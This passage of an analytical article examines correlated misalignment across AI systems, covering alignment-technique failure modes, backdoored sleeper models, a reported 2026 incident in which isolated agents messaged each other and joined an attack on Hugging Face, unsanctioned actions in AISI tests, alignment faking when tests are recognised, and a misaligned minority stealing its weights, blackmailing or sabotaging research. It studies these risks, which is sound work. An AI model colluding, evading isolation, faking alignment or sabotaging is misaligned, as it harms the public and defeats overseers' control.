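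The vote's only failure had another cause. A server error made one call to Gemini fail, leaving two models, and the voting rule then required both to report a hazard statement. Qwen left one out, so the vote lost it. Although nobody had changed the design, the vote had gone from a two-out-of-three structure, which fails when two models make the same omission, to an any-one structure, which fails when either model omits a statement. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the voting rule like any other component, including what it does when a model is unavailable. They calculate that if the voting rule itself failed 5% of the time, this would largely cancel the vote's advantage over Gemini alone.

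### From wrong answers to misaligned acts

All of these studies measured mistakes rather than misalignment. Whether AI systems from different developers would become misaligned together depends partly on whether their developers' alignment methods share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, defined as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

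Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit the way developers train models today. One rewards a model for answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), another replaces some or all of the human ratings with an AI's, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that the three have five failure modes in common:

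- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly.
- Checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

The last of these threatens all of the seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals. Its main weakness is that such systems would probably be less capable, which developers might not accept.

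Dung and Mai mainly asked whether one developer can make an AI system safer by combining several techniques. Their analysis also matters for a population of systems, because RLHF is a standard part of training many language models. If one of these conditions holds, it could make several developers' systems misaligned at the same time, even if the developers never share data or code.

Systems that share a failure mode don't necessarily fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that checking work is no easier than doing it, and that in that case each of three developers' systems independently has a 50% chance of being misaligned. Otherwise, none is misaligned. Each system then has a 10% overall chance of being misaligned, and the chance that all three are is 2.5%. That is 25 times what it would be if the failures were independent, but only a quarter of what it would be if they were perfectly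 correlated.

Dung and Mai reached their ratings by argument and do not provide probabilities like these. They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and they leave some cells of their table undecided. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but they warn in the text that the AIs working on the parts may be prone to both.

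Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when they encountered a hidden trigger. Standard alignment methods, including RLHF and training on deliberately difficult examples, could fail to remove this behavior even when combined. The experiment shows that these methods can fail together, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### What can one incident show?

The most striking case of AI systems misbehaving together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported the following month that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

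If each running agent counts as one component, 58% of the population failed in one event. A single event isn't enough to estimate the correlation between failures, because that correlation depends on how much the share of agents that fail varies from one occasion to the next. Independent agents that each had a 58% chance of joining the attack would also produce about 700 attackers out of 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 17.

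The July incident, in which 58% of the agents joined an attack, is not enough on its own to determine p or ρ. Suppose it was one of twenty similar tests. If the same share joined in every test, p is 0.58 and ρ is about zero. If no agent joined in the other nineteen, p is 0.03 and ρ is about 0.57.

The messages are better evidence of dependence than the number of attackers. Agents that communicate can recruit each other or share methods, so one failure may well cause others, and independence is hard to defend whatever the value of ρ. If the agents were all copies of one model and n counts trained models, the whole episode would be a single failure, and it would be no evidence of whether another developer's model would have joined.

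Two incidents in 2026, one at Meta and one at Google, occurred during tests by the same outside firm, which is a possible common cause. For instance, a mistake in how the firm isolated the systems it was testing could have affected both developers even if their models shared no flaw. We therefore can't treat the incidents as independent evidence about p, and they aren't clear evidence of correlated misalignment either.

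Giving many developers' models the same scenario removes some of these differences, since every model faces the same temptation under the same conditions. If most of them misbehave, the scenario is evidently difficult for models in general. But repeated runs still cover only one scenario, and they may be independent given that scenario. Estimating ρ would require many scenarios, with a record of which models misbehaved in each.

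Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allow a rough check for another kind of dependence, within a test run. AISI saw 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in just 10 runs. If the actions were independent and equally likely in every run, their number per run would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 19/122, or 0.156. The expected number of runs with at least one action would be:

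122 × (1 − e^(−0.156)) ≈ 18

The 19 actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, the chance of their falling in so few runs would be far below one in a million, so they were clearly clustered.

It is less clear why the actions clustered. AISI tested two models, but a difference between them probably isn't enough to explain it. If one model was much more prone to such actions, they would cluster in its runs even if they were otherwise independent. But if each model had half of the runs and one took all 19 actions, the expected number of runs with any action would still be about 16. To bring that down to 10, the more prone model would need to have had only about 13 of the 122 runs. Some runs may instead have offered more opportunities, or one unsanctioned action may tend to lead to the next. In either case, the clustering concerns repeated actions by one system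 and does not measure how often two systems fail together.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Serious misaligned acts may be so rare that a test finds none. If a system completes N independent trials without a failure, its failure probability p could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence. This bound is the value of p at which the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN), drops to 5%, which happens when pN is about 3. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a p of about 0.3%.

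This standard is very demanding for some of the risks discussed earlier. In the example of twelve systems, each could have at most about a 1 in 12,000 chance of failing per year. Supporting that number with trials alone would take about 36,000 system-years without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. In the chemical study, GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs, which would put its failure probability below about 4% if the runs were independent. But they covered only seven substances, and the other models' failures clustered by substance. If each substance counts as one trial, the upper limit is 35%.

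Joint failures are even harder to measure. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 trials and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million trials. Showing at 95% confidence that the true joint failure rate is no higher would take about 300 million shared trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it either.

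Unlike most ordinary software, AI systems may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Dung and Mai point to tentative evidence that capable models may pretend to share human goals. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned and behaves well in every test it recognises. If it recognises them all, passing more tests will never bring that chance below 5%. Several developers' models might also recognise the same tests, and their good test results would then all be misleading at once.

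Correlations between wrong answers also can't be used as estimates of correlations between misaligned acts. A model gets a mathematics question wrong because it lacks some knowledge or skill. A misaligned act requires an aim that the developer did not intend, and the ability and opportunity to act on it. Two models could miss the same questions but have different aims, or they could rarely share a mistake but have the same dangerous aim because their developers trained them in similar ways. The correlation for misalignment might therefore be higher or lower than the 0.39 that Kohli measured.

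When an AI system that guards against other AI systems fails to notice an attack, it makes a mistake of judgement. The measurements on judges are therefore better evidence about guards missing the same attack than about attackers being misaligned together. These measurements make it hard to justify calculating the chance that all the guards miss an attack by multiplying their separate chances of missing it.

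## Does making AI systems more different from each other lower the risk?

If AI systems tend to fail together, making them less alike, for example by training them on different data or using systems from different developers, brings their failures closer to independence. This lowers the risk if a catastrophe requires most of the systems to be misaligned, but raises it if a few are enough.

*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, a forum post, considers someone who has several AI models and fully trusts none of them. They can run many copies of the most trusted model or divide the work among different models. Copies of one model are probably either all misaligned or all aligned. The post quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who contrasts this with Google, where probably less than 1% of employees are spies. Using only the most trusted model gives the best chance that no system is misaligned,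 while a mixture gives the best chance that at least some systems are aligned.

### The danger function

The danger function, d(x), determines which of these matters more. It is the probability of catastrophe when a share x of the running systems is misaligned. The share counts running copies, so a model that does half the work counts as half the population. We assume that d(0) = 0, meaning no catastrophe happens if every system is aligned.

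A k-out-of-n structure is a danger function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the misaligned fraction x reaches k/n. Other danger functions rise gradually. With a convex function such as d(x) = x², each additional misaligned system adds more danger than the one before, and a half-misaligned population is a quarter as dangerous as a fully misaligned one. With a concave function such as d(x) = √x, the first misaligned systems add the most danger, and a half-misaligned population is 71% as dangerous.

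Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The average value of x is then 0.1, no matter how the systems depend on each other. If they are perfectly correlated, x is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the risk is 0.1 × d(1). If the systems are independent and there are very many of them, x is almost always close to 0.1, and the risk is close to d(0.1).

If the danger function d is convex, independence is the safest case and perfect correlation the most dangerous. By Jensen's inequality, the average of d(x) is never below d at the average x, so no kind of dependence can bring the risk below d(0.1), the risk under independence. A convex d also never rises above the straight line from 0 to d(1), so no kind of dependence can push the risk above 0.1 × d(1), the risk under perfect correlation. If d is concave, the order is reversed.

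The table shows this for a very large population with d(1) = 1. Its middle column uses the earlier example of an untested training method, which is equally likely to give every system a 1% or a 19% chance of being misaligned.

| Danger function | Perfectly correlated | Untested training method | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 10% | 1.8% | 1% |
| x | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| √x | 10% | 27% | 32% |
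| Catastrophe if x is at least 50% | 10% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Catastrophe if x is at least 15% | 10% | 50% | about 0 |
| Catastrophe if x is at least 5% | 10% | 50% | about 100% |

The last three functions are neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to them. With a threshold of 15%, the partly correlated population is the most dangerous of the three, so reducing a very high correlation could raise the risk before lowering it.

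Independence is safer than perfect correlation if a population that is 10% misaligned is less than a tenth as dangerous as one that is entirely misaligned. That is plausible for seizing power, but much less plausible for releasing a pathogen, where a tenth of the systems could be far more than enough.

Between the extremes, the pairwise correlation ρ alone determines the risk only in special cases. For d(x) = x² and a large population, the risk is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which falls steadily as ρ falls. For d(x) = x⁵, which is also convex, the kind of dependence also matters. The shared-outcome model described earlier gives a risk of 1.0% at ρ = 0.1, while the beta-binomial model gives only 0.3% at a higher correlation, ρ = 0.2.

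### Lower correlation or safer systems?

In a follow-up from February 2026, the post's author modelled a large population whose systems share a training process. With probability p, the process tends to produce misaligned systems. Each system independently departs from the shared outcome with probability e. A bad process therefore leaves a share 1 − e of the systems misaligned, and a good one leaves a share e. The danger function is c × x^h, where c is the probability of catastrophe if every system is misaligned and h sets the curvature. It is convex if h is above 1 and concave if h is below 1. The risk is:

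p × c × (1 − e)^h + (1 − p) × c × e^h

Lowering p or c reduces the risk as long as e is below one half. So does raising h, which means making a partly misaligned population less dangerous. Raising e makes the systems more diverse, which can lower or raise the risk. The paper claims that any diversification raises the risk when h is below 1.

A counterexample is p = 0.9, h = 0.5 and c = 1. The risk is 90% at e = 0, rises to 90.6% when e is about 0.01, and then falls, reaching 88.5% at e = 0.1. The claim therefore holds for small departures from uniformity in this example, but not in general.

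The reason is that e changes not only the correlation but also each system's own chance of being misaligned, p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which drops from 90% to 82% in the example. When the shared outcome is usually bad, departing from it usually makes a system safer. A fair comparison holds each system's chance of misalignment at 82%. Perfectly correlated systems would then carry a risk of 82%, compared with 88.5% for the diverse population, so the diverse population is more dangerous, as Jensen's inequality implies.

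When the shared outcome is usually good, the same flaw makes diversity look less useful than it is. With p = 0.1, h = 2 and c = 1, raising e from 0 to 0.1 lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%, and raising it further to 0.3 increases the risk to 13%. But these changes also raise each system's chance of being misaligned from 10% to 18% and then to 34%. If we instead set e to 0.05 and lower p to 0.056, which keeps each system's chance at 10%, the risk falls to 5.2%.

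A developer who tries an unfamiliar training method to make one model different from the rest may well also make that model safer or less safe. The overall effect on risk depends on both the added difference and the change in safety.

### Is danger convex?

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* lists several ways in which an aligned minority could prevent a catastrophe. It could tell people what the misaligned systems are planning, reveal abilities that those systems are hiding, or help people understand research that those systems would rather keep obscure. Even if nobody can tell which side is honest, an open disagreement is evidence that at least one system is misaligned. These are reasons to expect convexity, meaning that the danger stays low until almost no aligned systems are left.

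A misaligned minority could also do great damage despite an aligned majority. It might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, leak valuable secrets, blackmail people or corrupt the data used to train later systems. Research may be especially fragile, since sabotaging 5% of the work might be enough to ruin some projects. These are reasons to expect concavity. In a third case, where one randomly chosen system makes a single critical decision, the relationship is linear because the probability of catastrophe equals the share of misaligned systems.

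The author thinks the first set of reasons is stronger, and that one good system is therefore more likely to be enough for safety than one bad system is to be enough for catastrophe. This judgement concerns the same dispute as the one over AGI projects, and the post offers no measurements to support it.

One commenter on *The Case for Mixed Deployment* doubts that a half-misaligned population is much less than half as dangerous as a fully misaligned one. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model doing all the work has a 30% chance of stealing its own weights. Relying on one model then carries a 15% risk. If exactly one of the two is misaligned and does half the work, the mixture is safer only if that model's chance of stealing its weights falls below 15%. The commenter suspects that having half as many opportunities makes very little difference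 to that chance.

The any-one formula supports the commenter. If the 30% comes from many independent attempts, halving their number leaves a 16.3% chance that at least one succeeds, because 1 − √0.7 is 0.163. For a model with a 90% chance, halving the attempts leaves 68%. Reducing the number of attempts therefore never makes danger convex by itself. Convexity has to come from something the aligned systems do, such as resisting, as the defenders do in the earlier model. The commenter expects this to have a larger effect but is unsure whether it would be enough to halve the risk. The commenter suggests testing it by giving a team two capable models, either of which may be misaligned, and measuring how safely the team can get useful work out of them.

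The post's danger function, d(x), also leaves out some effects of diversity. Misaligned systems from different sources might have incompatible goals or find it harder to coordinate, which would make a mixture safer than d(x) implies. Another commenter raises the opposite possibility, that the systems' aims are all biased in the same direction and they collude.

Diversifying may not be justified even if d(x) is more likely to be convex than concave. With a 10% chance of misalignment per system, going from perfect correlation to independence lowers the risk by 9 percentage points if d(x) = x², but raises it by almost 22 points if d(x) = √x. If these are the only two possibilities, diversifying lowers the overall risk only if the concave one is less than about 29% likely. Diversifying can reduce risk less when misalignment is rare, because the risk from identical systems is already low. At a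 50% chance per system, it would lower the risk by 25 points in the convex case and raise it by about 21 in the concave case.

### The case for an ecosystem of differing AIs

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader argument for diversity. The researchers, some of them at King's College London, argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI. They propose accepting some misalignment and relying on many AI agents with different, partly overlapping goals to keep any one from dominating, an approach they call "agentic neurodivergence".

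The impossibility argument builds on two results. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system expressive enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The group's *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* contrasts general AI with systems limited to simpler forms of arithmetic, which are predictable but not expressive enough for general intelligence.

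Results of this kind rule out a method that can verify every possible AI system. They don't rule out showing that a particular system behaves well in a particular job. They also don't constrain how likely a system is to be misaligned, so p could be one in a million or one half.

The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* claims that the chance of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided their objectives are "orthogonal", or unrelated. This is the all-must-fail formula, pⁿ. But different objectives don't guarantee independent failures. Agents with unrelated goals may all find it useful to gain money or computing power, and may share flaws from similar training. The preprint suggests that shared biases in training data may explain why the tested models resembled each other. The formula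 is also reassuring only if one harmless agent is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their ideas by having language models debate ten ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources. In one group, a human expert tried to provoke proprietary models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In the other, two open models tried to provoke the rest of a group of open models. The researchers analysed the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of 1,029 comments, and counted a marked combined shift in these as a change of opinion.

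The open models changed their opinions more often, and their comments formed more than twelve clusters of meaning, compared with about five at most for the proprietary models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience, but they acknowledge that the open group's second provocateur probably contributed to the difference. The proprietary group had only one provocateur and fewer than half as many models, so the comparison can't show how much of the variety comes from the models being open.

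A bigger problem is that the experiment measured what the models wrote in a debate, not whether a varied group is less likely to cause harm or whether some agents would stop another from acting. It therefore gives no estimate of the danger function.

The provocateurs influenced the open models easily, which could even be a warning sign. If aligned agents can persuade a misaligned one to change its position, a misaligned agent may also be able to persuade aligned ones, and then one failure causes others. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the proprietary models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already off course. The debates mainly tested their resistance to harmful positions, since the provocateurs were trying to push models towards extreme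 views. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that the open models' divergence risks misalignment if nobody controls it.

### Will AI systems be alike anyway?

Diversity may also be hard to achieve. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be similarly aligned or similarly misaligned, even if many organisations use them. Training a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will buy or copy an existing one. Those that train their own will imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will then use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would inherit the same alignment properties. More reckless developers may eventually build advanced systems too, but Hubinger expects these to be too far behind the best ones to be very dangerous.

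If this is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist side by side, so there will rarely be an aligned minority to expose a misaligned majority. The shape of the danger function would also hardly matter. With a 10% chance of misalignment and a correlation of 0.9, the risk is 9.1% for d(x) = x², almost the same as the 10% for identical systems. Hubinger concludes that the alignment of the first advanced system is critical, since later systems would probably share its flaws.

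Critics of the argument accept that developers will use similar algorithms but question whether this makes alignment similar. One points out that organisations train models further for different jobs, which could affect how well each is aligned. Hubinger replies that once a model is general enough, this training mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its underlying aims. Another critic expects developers to try many approaches while nobody knows how to align advanced AI. A third commenter agrees with Hubinger, noting that rival countries' military aircraft tend to have similar designs because everybody soon drops inferior ones.

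Several companies now train their own leading models, so the field is less uniform than if everyone licensed a single system. But these companies still use many of the same methods, and the measurements of wrong answers described earlier show that their models often make the same mistakes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI could support each other, points out that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. It suggests that AI agents are naturally less diverse than people, and that designers of economies in which AI agents trade may need to build in diversity deliberately.

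The cheapest ways to make AI systems differ may also be the least effective. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* recommends varying the later stages of training and the instructions that models receive, because a developer can then make many variants from one expensive base model, whereas varying the first stage would require training a new base model for each variant. But variants of one base model share whatever flaws it already has. If Hubinger is right that later training rarely changes a model's aims, the variants could differ in style and still all be misaligned.

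### When the different system is less safe

So far, every system has had the same chance of being misaligned. But a developer who wants a different system may have to accept one that is more likely to be misaligned. Suppose the best available model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. The developer could add a near copy, also at 5%, that shares so many of the first model's flaws that there is a 4% chance both are misaligned. Or the developer could add a very different model that has a 15% chance of being misaligned, independently of the first. The table assumes that the two models share the work equally and that d(1) = 1.

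| What causes a catastrophe | Best model alone | With the near copy | With the different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned model | 5% | 6% | 19.3% |
| d(x) = x | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| d(x) = x² | 5% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| d(x) = x⁵ | 5% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Only both together | 5% | 4% | 0.75% |

If one misaligned model is enough to cause harm, the risk is lowest when the developer uses only the best model. If both must be misaligned, the different model is a far better addition than the near copy, and would remain so until its chance of being misaligned reached 80%. Even with the convex danger function d(x) = x², giving the different model half the work raises the risk slightly. Giving it 23% of the work lowers the risk to 4.0%, which is better than either of the other options.

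*The Case for Mixed Deployment* works through a larger example with one relatively safe type of AI and nine riskier ones. There is a 20% chance that all ten types are misaligned and a 20% chance that none is. In the remaining 60% of cases, each type is misaligned independently, with a 10% chance for the safe type and 20% for each of the others. Using only the safe type gives a risk of 26%. If d(x) = x⁵, the best mixture gives the safe type about 19% of the work and lowers the risk to about 20%.

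Nearly all of that 20% comes from the case in which every type is misaligned, when no mixture can lower the risk. The mixture removes almost all of the other 6 percentage points. An equal division among the ten types does almost as well, but it is a poor choice if danger is less convex. Its risk is 23% for d(x) = x², 31% for d(x) = x and 44% for d(x) = √x, while the safe type alone stays at 26%. For any exponent above 1, moving a small enough part of the work to the riskier types still lowers the risk, because a small misaligned minority then adds very little danger.

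The same trade-off arises when a developer combines several alignment techniques in one system. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If one working technique is enough and the ten fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, ten times the failure rate of the single technique. They conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often.

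In the common-shock model, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are more reliable than the single technique only if the chance of a shock that defeats all ten is below about 1%. That means a beta factor below about 10%, so more than about 90% of each technique's failures must have causes that the others don't share. This would be hard to assume for the techniques closest to current practice, because Dung and Mai found that they share many failure modes.
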